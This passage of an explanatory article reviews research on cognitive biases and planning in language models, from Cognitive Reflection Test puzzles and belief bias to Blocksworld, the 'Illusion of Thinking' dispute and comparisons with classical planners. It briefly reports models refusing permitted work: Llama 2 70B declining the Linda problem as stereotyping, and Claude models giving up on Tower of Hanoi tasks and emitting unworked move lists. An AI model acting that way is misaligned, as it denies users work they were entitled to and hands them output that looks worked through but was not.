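The smallest models mostly failed to understand the question. GPT-1, for example, answered one puzzle with "a lot". Babbage and curie got 15 percent of the puzzles right, but nearly all of these were widget puzzles, which a model can solve by repeating the number that appears most often in the prompt. Larger models gave intuitive wrong answers instead of nonsense, because a model has to understand a puzzle fairly well to make the intuitive error. The largest GPT-3 models made these errors more often than people did. The ChatGPT models largely stopped making them.

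All the CRT puzzles involve arithmetic, so Hagendorff and colleagues also wrote 50 semantic illusions, which are questions that contain a false assumption. A well-known example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. If a model missed the false assumption, the researchers asked it separately for the relevant fact, and counted its original answer as intuitive only if it gave that fact correctly. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave intuitive answers to 72 percent of the illusions and people to 64 percent. ChatGPT-3.5 identified the false assumption in 74 percent of them and ChatGPT-4 in 88 percent.

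Yax and colleagues (2024) found the same three stages with their own new versions of the CRT and other reasoning problems. They write in *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, a summary on Springer Nature Communities, that older models gave no sensible answers, intermediate ones made human-like errors, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. But few of the dozen models came close to matching the human mix of correct and intuitive answers, since most did far better or much worse. The questions hardest for people were not always the hardest for the models.

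### Quick answers can be right

The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, in 97 percent of answers for ChatGPT-3.5 and 85 percent for ChatGPT-4, whereas the earlier models had replied with a phrase or a single sentence. To test whether this written reasoning explained the improvement, Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer without an explanation, and the written steps disappeared. The share of correct answers changed by only 4 points for ChatGPT-3.5, which could easily be chance. For ChatGPT-4 it fell from 95 to 88 percent, and tempting wrong answers rose from 0 to 10 percent. Even without written reasoning, ChatGPT-4 usually avoided the intuitive error.

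Hagendorff and colleagues argue that a language model has no built-in way to deliberate internally, so its intuitive errors can only come from a process like System 1. If so, the same kind of process produced the correct answers that ChatGPT-4 gave to 88 percent of the problems without writing any steps, and answering directly can't by itself explain why an answer is wrong.

The bat-and-ball puzzle needs only a subtraction and a halving, which a model should be able to do in a single pass. GPT-3 probably failed because of what it had learned, not a lack of computation. ChatGPT-3.5 is good evidence for this. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning GPT-3-davinci-003, so the two models are probably about the same size, but the share of correct answers rose from 5 to 59 percent and stayed at about that level when the model couldn't write out steps.

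Evans and Stanovich don't define human intuition by its errors. Calling a model "System 1" because it answers in one pass is therefore little help in predicting whether it will give the intuitive wrong answer, 10 cents, to the bat-and-ball problem.

Writing out steps did help the older model. When Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the prompt, GPT-3-davinci-003's intuitive errors fell from 80 to 29 percent of its answers. Correct answers rose only from 5 to 28 percent, while other errors rose from 15 to 43 percent. These other errors offset more than half of the drop in intuitive errors, and occurred mostly because the model planned or carried out the algebra badly.

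### Had the models seen the puzzles before?

The most serious objection to these tests is that the questions or their answers may have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. This can make a model look more rational than it is if it has learned the solution, or more human if it has learned the mistake people famously make.

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 twelve classic problems from psychology. It answered six correctly and made a typical human error on each of the other six, including all three CRT puzzles. This human-like pattern did not hold when the problems were changed slightly. In Wason's card puzzle, GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7 when the cards were listed as A, K, 4 and 7, but chose A and K when they were listed as 4, 7, A and K. Another problem states that 15 percent of a city's cabs are blue and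 85 percent are green. Asked for the probability that the cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 said 20 percent, although those percentages leave no black cabs.

They also changed the bat-and-ball puzzle so that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat, which is impossible. GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. It may have answered the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one, though people might also miss the change, as they do in the Moses illusion.

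New versions of a puzzle are the usual remedy, and Hagendorff and colleagues designed theirs partly for this reason. Changing the numbers prevents a model from repeating a memorized answer, but not from using a memorized formula. Hagendorff and colleagues measured how quickly GPT-3-davinci-003 could pick up such a formula from solved examples in the prompt:

| Puzzle | Correct with no examples | Correct with examples |
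|---|---|---|
| Widgets | 2% | 92% after 2 examples |
| Doubling, as in the lily pads | 12% | 92% after 7 examples |
| Bat and ball | 0% | 78% after 30 examples |

Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have been trained on enough puzzles of this sort to learn the same shortcuts. The small gap in performance between ChatGPT-4 answering directly and writing out its reasoning doesn't show whether it did. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) points out that memorized answers should let direct answering catch up with chain of thought, which is roughly what happened on the CRT. A shortcut is less likely to explain the semantic illusions, because they vary much more and no formula solves them.

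Rewording can also lower scores on tests that don't involve intuition. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compared original exam questions with versions that referred to their subject indirectly. Most of the six models did worse on the indirect versions, and average accuracy fell by 20 points in law and ethics. Such a drop is a reason to suspect that the models saw the original questions in training, but the indirect versions may also be harder to follow.

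It is harder to find out whether a model has seen a puzzle before than whether a person has, because an experimenter can ask the person. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, checked whether models named the problems they were answering. Most named the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, but only Google's Bard named any of the others. A model that doesn't name a problem may still have seen it in training.

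### Errors that people don't make

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models twelve tasks, mostly about probability, and ran each task ten times. They separated the errors that psychologists had found in people from all other errors. Converted to counts, their results are as follows:

| Model | Correct | Typical human error | Other error | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
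| Claude 2 | 78 | 15 | 26 | 1 |
| Bard | 71 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 26 | 53 | 1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 29 | 4 | 84 | 3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 26 | 20 | 73 | 1 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 24 | 0 | 46 | 50 |

Most of each model's wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. Claude 2 had the highest share of human-like errors, with 15 of its 41 wrong answers. In one answer to the Monty Hall problem, the smallest Llama 2 wrote that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, but concluded that it made no difference. In a version of Wason's puzzle, Bard correctly identified the two letters it had to turn over, but gave only one of them as its answer. The largest Llama 2 often refused to answer. It objected that a question about a bank clerk named Linda contained harmful gender stereotypes.

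The same model could also be right in one run and wrong in the next. Hagendorff and colleagues used a temperature of 0, as did Binz and Schulz for these problems, so they recorded only the most probable answer. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi kept the default settings, so their results show more of the variation an ordinary user would see.

These results agree fairly well with those of Hagendorff and colleagues where the two studies tested similar models. In Hagendorff and colleagues' CRT tests, ChatGPT-3.5 gave wrong answers 41 percent of the time and the tempting answer 15 percent of the time, so about 37 percent of its errors were human-like. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's tests, the figure for GPT-3.5 was 33 percent (26 of 79). Strongly human-like errors seem to have been typical of the large GPT-3 models on puzzles with one obvious trap, not of language models in general.

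Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also included easier versions of three problems, which give more context and which people solve more often. Only one of these, a problem about interpreting an AIDS test, was easier for the models, except for Llama 2. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the models had probably seen the classic wordings in training.

### Believable conclusions

Belief bias provides a better test of human-like error, because researchers can write endless new arguments with the same logical form. Take this argument: every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. It sounds reasonable. Now replace essay writers with professors: every student reads, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors. People are much less likely to call this second argument valid, but both have the form

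All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are C.

The form is invalid. Suppose Ann is a student who reads, Ben is a reader who isn't a student, and there is nobody else. If only Ben writes essays, both premises of the first argument are true and its conclusion is false. If only Ben is a professor, the second argument also has true premises and a false conclusion.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new problems of this kind to avoid contamination, and gave them to people and to several models from Google and OpenAI. Both groups tended to accept an argument, valid or not, if its conclusion was believable. An unbelievable conclusion had a weaker effect on people and most of the models. The problems that people got wrong more often also tended to be harder for the models. The models' confidence, measured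 by the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers, was also lower on problems that took people longer.

The effect depended on the difficulty of the task. People and models almost always completed "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with the logical answer, that seas are smaller than puddles. Both did better on Wason's card puzzle when the rule described a realistic situation, such as a legal drinking age, but they made different errors. People often picked the two cards that the rule mentioned. Models made this mistake less often but were more likely to pick a card to which the rule didn't apply.

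Lampinen and colleagues use these findings to question proposals to add a symbolic System 2. Like people, a single network answered some problems logically and others according to belief, although nobody had built two systems into it. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned to decide between conflicting responses, and that better training or prompting could strengthen this ability. The simple comparisons support this, since a few solved examples made Chinchilla, a strongly biased model, almost perfectly accurate. On the harder tasks, however, examples helped only a little and did not remove the bias.

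Belief bias may also have a different cause in models than in people. A model could copy the mistakes in human writing, or it could learn to favour believable statements because most of the text it has to predict is believable. Lampinen and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

The best recent models show almost no belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared models' accuracy when logic and belief agreed with their accuracy when the two conflicted. Twelve of the 14 models did better when logic and belief agreed, and the average difference across all 14 was 10.8 points. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, dropped from 82.0 to 35.2 percent when they conflicted, while Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped only from 100.0 to 99.2 percent. Qwen3-Next Thinking, which was trained to reason in writing, still dropped from 86.3 to 58.3 percent.

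Prompting for written steps doesn't guarantee it either. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were told to analyse the premises step by step and ignore how plausible the statements were. They often wrote a seemingly logical argument for whichever verdict matched the statements' plausibility, which resembles the after-the-fact justifications that Wason and Evans found in people.

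Researchers now treat belief bias as something to measure separately from accuracy. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a 2026 competition on judging syllogisms scored each system as

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect measures how much believability affects the system's judgments. The score equals the accuracy when there is no content effect, and the accuracy divided by about 1.7 when the content effect is 1. This keeps a system from winning by being right mainly about believable arguments.

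### Gambles

Many of the best-known human biases concern choices rather than puzzles. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 over 13,000 choices between gambles and found that its largest version chose better than chance but worse than people. They then tested for six biases that Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described, and GPT-3 showed three. It preferred certain outcomes to risky ones, gave small probabilities too much weight, and chose differently when the same gamble was presented as a loss instead of a gain (the framing effect). It did not show the other three, which include people's tendency to care more about the difference between $10 and $20 than the difference between $110 and $120.

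By 2025, models often did better than people at such tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 360 people. They reworded the tasks and changed the payoffs to limit contamination from training data. In one task, players repeatedly draw cards from four decks without knowing the odds. Two decks pay more at first but produce a net loss over time. All five models learned to avoid those decks better than people did.

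In another task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet on its colour. With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, people bet cautiously, at around 25 percent, and they bet more as the odds improved. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90 percent at any odds. Li and colleagues describe this as rigid, but it is close to the best strategy for maximising the expected score. If a correct guess wins the amount staked and a wrong one loses it, a stake of b on the more common colour gains 0.6b − 0.4b = 0.2b on average, so a larger stake is always better. These two models had the highest scores. The behaviour is certainly unlike that of people, but it isn't an intuitive error. (Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, usually bet less than 30 percent and scored worse than people.)

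### Does more reasoning remove bias?

If written reasoning works like System 2, more of it should reduce bias, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and collected 2.8 million responses. The models' responses were consistent with the bias being tested in 18 to 57 percent of cases. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reports that two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models but showed no comparable advantage on the remaining biases.

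Kraishan varied the amount of reasoning directly. The test consisted of 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases, and each came in a neutral version and one with an irrelevant detail designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, the detail is a number that pulls estimates towards itself. Models chose from a numbered scale, and the bias score was

s = k × (average choice with the detail − average choice without it) / (n − 1)

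where n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. On an 11-point scale, a shift of three options in that direction gives a score of 0.3.

Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly. On average, their answers shifted by 0.031 more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Bias also didn't fall reliably as models wrote more. Irrelevant details did influence the models, but mostly not as they influence people. Of the six biases, only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. Framing reliably shifted them in the opposite direction, three other biases leaned that way, and availability, the habit of judging by whatever comes easily to mind, had no clear effect.

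However, the study tested a fairly narrow range of reasoning lengths. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 tokens even when Kraishan allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting above zero. The results for individual biases are also uncertain, because there were only five problems per bias. What a model writes may matter more than how much it writes. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five problems, though the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

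Reasoning can also make a model more responsive to some kinds of influence. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents (language models that operate a website by themselves) buy groceries in a simulated online shop. Each agent chose between two products in six categories, such as milk and pasta, with reasoning either switched off or set to high. The researchers tested two nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer a choice without restricting it. One nudge preselected a product, and the other labelled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction.

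The nudges favoured each product equally often, so agents that ignored them would choose the favoured product half the time. Agents kept the preselected product 92 percent of the time without reasoning and 86 percent with high reasoning. They chose the product with the customer-satisfaction label 96 percent of the time without reasoning and 98 percent with high reasoning. Halimeh and colleagues had predicted both changes from dual-process theory, arguing that a default works automatically while a social cue works only if someone thinks about it.

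The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. Reasoning nearly eliminated Gemini 3.5 Flash's bias toward the default, which it kept 84 percent of the time without reasoning and 48 percent with it. Reasoning raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label from 91 to 99 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the label every time, with or without reasoning, so reasoning could not increase the effect.

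Following the label is not clearly a mistake. When two cartons of milk look much the same, other customers' satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose one, and a careful human shopper might use it too. A preselected box is much weaker evidence about the milk. More reasoning may therefore have led the agents to rely more on relevant information and less on an arbitrary default. But a shop can choose which products to promote with labels, and the agents could not check whether the satisfaction ratings were genuine.

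## Can language models plan?

Planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. It requires the hypothetical thinking that psychologists assign to System 2, because a planner has to consider where an action would lead before taking it. Kambhampati and colleagues, the planning researchers who called language models "a giant pseudo System 1", have tested many models on a simple block-stacking task.

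### A problem with three blocks

In a classical planning task, the planner knows every relevant fact and nothing happens by chance. The task consists of an initial state, a set of possible actions, and a goal. The initial state lists the facts that are true at the start. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. An action a is possible in state s if s contains all its preconditions, and it leads to the state

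s′ = (s without the facts that a makes false) plus the facts that a makes true

A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end.

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem. A hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block, or stack it on another block. The hand holds one block at a time and can only take or build on a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top. Suppose C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

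| Action | Why it is possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | The hand is empty, and C is clear and on A | The hand holds C |
| Put down C | The hand holds C | A, B and C are on the table |
| Pick up B | The hand is empty, and B is clear and on the table | The hand holds B |
| Stack B on C | The hand holds B, and C is clear | B is on C |
| Pick up A | The hand is empty, and A is clear and on the table | The hand holds A |
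| Stack A on B | The hand holds A, and B is clear | A is on B, and B is on C |

Like the bat-and-ball puzzle, this problem has a tempting wrong first move. B is already clear, so the hand could immediately put it on C and achieve half of the goal. But C is on top of A, so the hand would then have to take the new pile apart to reach A.

A classical planner is a symbolic program that searches possible sequences of actions for a valid plan. A validator is a simpler program that carries out a given plan step by step, checking that each action's preconditions are met and that the plan reaches the goal. Both work without any understanding of the objects involved, such as blocks.

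### The same problem with new names

Suppose someone replaces "pick up" with "qavo" and "clear" with "zib" wherever they occur, so that the hand can only qavo something that is zib. A classical planner only checks whether two symbols are the same, so it runs the same search as before and its plan is just as good. A language model has learned from many texts about stacking things, and probably from solved Blocksworld problems too. If it relies on the familiar words, it should do worse without them.

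A lower score doesn't prove that a model was only repeating what it had read, because random strings may also be harder to copy accurately. People would presumably find them harder too.

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) suspected that language models could answer everyday planning questions by recalling a suitable plan instead of working one out, so they included renamed problems in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported how newer models did on 600 of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps.

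With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3 percent of the problems with their usual names and 4.3 percent of the renamed ones. Without an example, it solved one of the 600 renamed problems. The best of the ten ordinary language models, Llama 3.1 405B, reached 62.6 percent with the usual names, but none of the ten reached 5 percent on the renamed problems. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

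Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the translation from the new names back to the old ones, but its score rose only to 10 percent. Language models are good at translating, so GPT-4 could in principle have restored the original problem and solved it as often as before. It evidently had trouble combining these two steps, though it could do each separately.

### What o1 changed

A week after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, Valmeekam and colleagues ran the same tests on it. A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to Logistics, a set of delivery problems.

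| Test | Problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% |
| The same, with PlanBench's new names | 600 | 52.8% |
| The same, with newly generated random names | 600 | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% |
| Logistics with random names | 200 | 52% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6% |

Earlier models had solved none of the problems with random names, so o1-preview's score of 37.3 percent was a large improvement. But o1-preview still depended heavily on the words used in a problem, and its score fell quickly as plans grew longer. Most of the larger problems it solved took fewer than 28 steps.

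The model was also poor at recognising when no plan exists. The researchers made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal. The model correctly called 27 of them impossible, gave an empty answer for 19, and wrote out a full plan for the other 54. With random names, it called 11.5 percent of the solvable problems impossible.

These results cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and almost nothing for Fast Downward. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that o1 adds "System 2-like abilities" to an ordinary language model but does not guarantee that its plans are correct. They had doubted that language models could plan, but accepted that extra training and written reasoning had made a real difference.

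### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple revived the doubts with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
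| Checker jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers swap sides in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River crossing | Get n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks world | Merge two stacks of blocks into one in a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini about 25 times on each puzzle size, using a simulator to check every move. On the smallest puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as or better than models with it, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell to almost zero with or without reasoning.

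Two further results seemed to show that difficulty alone did not explain the failures. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limit. The models also did no better when the prompt included a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, even though following an algorithm should be easier than devising one. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

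Within days, a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the design of the tests. Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen later said that the reply was a joke and full of errors. Several of its objections are still worth considering, because other people raised them too or because readers can check them directly.

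Lawsen objected that the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles have too many moves for a model to write down. At Lawsen's estimate of about 10 tokens per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens could list the 4,095 moves for 12 disks but not the 8,191 for 13. This objection was sound for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. But it can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255.

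A model may still give up on a list that it has room to write. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, reran the Hanoi puzzle and described the results in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through them. Claude Opus 4 called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone" and declined to do it by hand. Giving up in this way explains both the shorter reasoning and the early errors, since a list written without working can go wrong at any point. Chan added that a person would also make mistakes in 1,023 moves and would sensibly write a program instead.

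DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of its eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles. If each of the 255 moves had the same independent chance of being right, that chance would be about 99.3 percent (0.9933²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.18). At that rate, the model would solve 43 percent of puzzles with seven disks, 3 percent with nine, and 0.1 percent with ten. Accuracy can therefore collapse over a few sizes even if the model works the same way throughout, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

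Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed at a temperature of 0. That rules out random sampling as the cause, but the most probable token can also be wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, which fits Chan's observation better than a constant error rate.

In the river-crossing puzzle, no more than five pairs can cross if the boat holds three people. The original study included larger groups and counted every attempt at these unsolvable puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these cases and pointed out that the models they tested already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

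Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right, though there were only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are common in training data, so writing one may require only memory. The objection is fair, but it also implies that the puzzle is a poor test of planning, because anyone who knows the rule can find each next move without looking ahead. A long list of moves therefore mostly measures how accurately a model follows a procedure.

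In the most useful replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that it didn't have to write out a long list. Each new request started from the position the model had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so long outputs were not the only problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and had trouble from four disks on. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

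In river crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with the solvable puzzles for a two-person boat, which the Apple team's models had failed to solve. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs in a three-person boat, so the number of pairs is a bad measure of difficulty. With four seats, one pair can ferry all the others across by repeating the same trip, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but hardly any planning. With three seats, few sequences of crossings are legal, and the model has to search for one.

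Another response, *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025), compares the drop in written reasoning to the way people disengage System 2 when a task overwhelms them. In a 1966 experiment by Kahneman and Jackson Beatty, people's pupils widened as they memorised more digits, but only up to around six or seven. The curves for pupil size and written reasoning look alike, but the paper proposes experiments but doesn't report any. Chan's explanation also requires no parallel with human effort, because the models wrote that the list was too long.

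Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* presented MAKER, a system built from language models that completed a Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake. The result shows that engineers can control the small errors that ruin a long list of moves, but not that a single model could complete the task in one attempt.

The Apple study seems to be good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable over hundreds of steps. It is weak evidence of a fundamental barrier, and newer models soon produced much longer plans.

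### Language models against the best planners

The strongest results on planning are in Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they revised in 2026 to include newer models. They took eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks of each kind, so no model could have seen them before. These tasks were far harder than PlanBench's 600 problems. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans took over 1,000 steps.

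Each model had one attempt per task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the formal description of the task, two solved examples from other kinds of problem, and a checklist of common mistakes. A validator checked every plan. For comparison, three leading classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The best of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won one of the competition's main tracks.

In the table, the second number for each language model is its score after Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. The planner's score stays the same.

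| Problem (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 21 → 12 | 34 → 31 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches to children with allergies | 23 | 38 → 33 | 44 → 40 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 10 → 3 | 25 → 18 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 35 → 28 | 36 → 35 |
| Rovers: explore a planet with several vehicles | 31 | 14 → 10 | 16 → 15 |
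| Sokoban: push boxes to marked places | 22 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 → 38 | 45 → 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 27 → 21 | 30 → 34 |
| **All 360 tasks** | **234** | **205 → 152** | **245 → 231** |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, all with the usual names. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 with the usual names and 93 with random names. GPT-5 roughly matched LAMA, an older planner that solved 204, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners.

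Gemini's lead of 11 tasks depends on the mix of problems. It was well ahead in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, and well behind in Rovers and Miconic. Using the best of the three classical planners for each kind of problem would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. Chance also affects the scores. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with meaningful ones, although renaming is unlikely to make a task easier. It is safer to conclude that the best language model had matched the planners than that it had overtaken them.

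Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss from renaming is more impressive than the lead. It lost only 14 tasks, or 6 percent, while GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its score. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, for example by noticing that the rules described pushing boxes around a grid. It may then have used methods that it had learned for those problems.

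Gemini never named the other four kinds of problem, yet it lost only seven tasks on them, the same number as on the four it recognised. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its success, though this evidence isn't conclusive, because a model might recognise a problem without writing that it has. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, apparently because it had to make up for the missing words.

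Several models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps for the lift problem. These plans are also evidence against a fixed limit of a few hundred steps. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to training for reasoning.

The planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically took seconds on the tasks they solved, while DeepSeek-R1 requires more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. A language model therefore uses far more computing resources than necessary when someone has already written the problem in a planner's formal language. Its advantage may lie with problems that nobody has formalised.

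### Are the plans any good?

A valid plan can be longer than necessary. In Blocksworld, one can always put every block on the table and then build the goal from scratch, and Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro do this often. Their scoring accepted any valid plan. Finding a shortest plan is generally much harder, and they expected classical planners to keep a decisive advantage at finding one.

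Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested this in April 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro. They used Blocksworld problems in which the blocks needed for the goal, the target blocks, are buried in separate towers. The length of the shortest plan then follows from a formula:

shortest length = 2 × (number of blocks on top of the targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

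Each covering block takes two actions, one to unstack it and one to put it down. Each target except the lowest takes two more, one to pick it up and one to stack it. In their simplest problem with several towers, seven blocks cover one target and three cover the other, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

| Problems | Number | Gemini 3 Pro: valid plans (shortest) | LAMA: valid plans (shortest) |
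|---|---|---|---|
| One target in ever taller towers | 48 | 13 (13) | 2 (2) |
| One target in each of ever more towers | 43 | 14 (9) | 5 (2) |
| Taller towers, more towers and more targets | 33 | 16 (16) | 7 (6) |
| Two targets in each tower | 50 | 18 (5) | 10 (5) |

On the first three sets, Gemini found a valid plan for only 43 of 124 problems, but 38 of those plans were as short as possible. One of them had 766 steps and solved a problem with 104 targets. When Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the problems as changes to an abstract network of points and arrows, with no mention of blocks or towers, the number of valid plans hardly changed. A planner designed to guarantee the shortest plans solved at most one of the 174 problems.

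The comparison favors Gemini, however, because the classical planners had only 60 seconds per problem, against 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. The problems are also easy once the towers are treated as independent, since clearing each target and then stacking the targets gives a shortest plan. Gemini seems to have used this method, while a general-purpose planner searches through a huge number of combinations. With two targets in each tower, the method no longer works, and most of Gemini's valid plans were longer than necessary, typically by 25 to 35 percent. On two of these problems, LAMA found a shortest plan and Gemini did not.

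When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, regardless of the problem's size. Claude Sonnet 5.5 similarly needed around 30 tokens per swap in the room-swapping test. This pattern suggests that Gemini worked through the steps one after another. It tended to fail when its reasoning had already become very long.

Those failures can be hard to spot. At least ten of Gemini's 35 invalid plans for the tall towers had the right number of steps, so they may have been correct except for a slip such as a wrong block. A classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, but Gemini often returned an invalid plan that looked much like a valid one, and it took a validator to tell the difference.

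## Do language models need a separate logic or planning module?

In the planning experiments, a validator only graded the finished plans. The architectural claim is that a system can't reason reliably unless it includes a symbolic module of this kind. Engineers have combined language models with such modules in three main ways. The model can translate a problem into a formal language for another program to solve. It can propose an answer for another program to check, as in Nye and colleagues' system, which uses a minimal world model. Or a controller can decide whether a fast or a slow solver should handle each problem.

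### Translating for a solver

Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, had language models translate short texts into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations. A theorem prover, Prover9, then tried to derive the conclusion from the premises. It returned "true" if the conclusion followed, "false" if its negation followed, and "uncertain" if neither did. (Joshua Tenenbaum worked on both LINC and the 2021 proposal.)

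In one of their examples, the premises are that people who read a book gain knowledge and that Harry read the book *Walden*, and the question is whether Harry gains knowledge.

| Part of the text | A complete translation | The model's translation |
|---|---|---|
| The rule about reading | For all x and y: if Person(x), Reads(x, y) and Book(y), then Gains(x, Knowledge) | The same |
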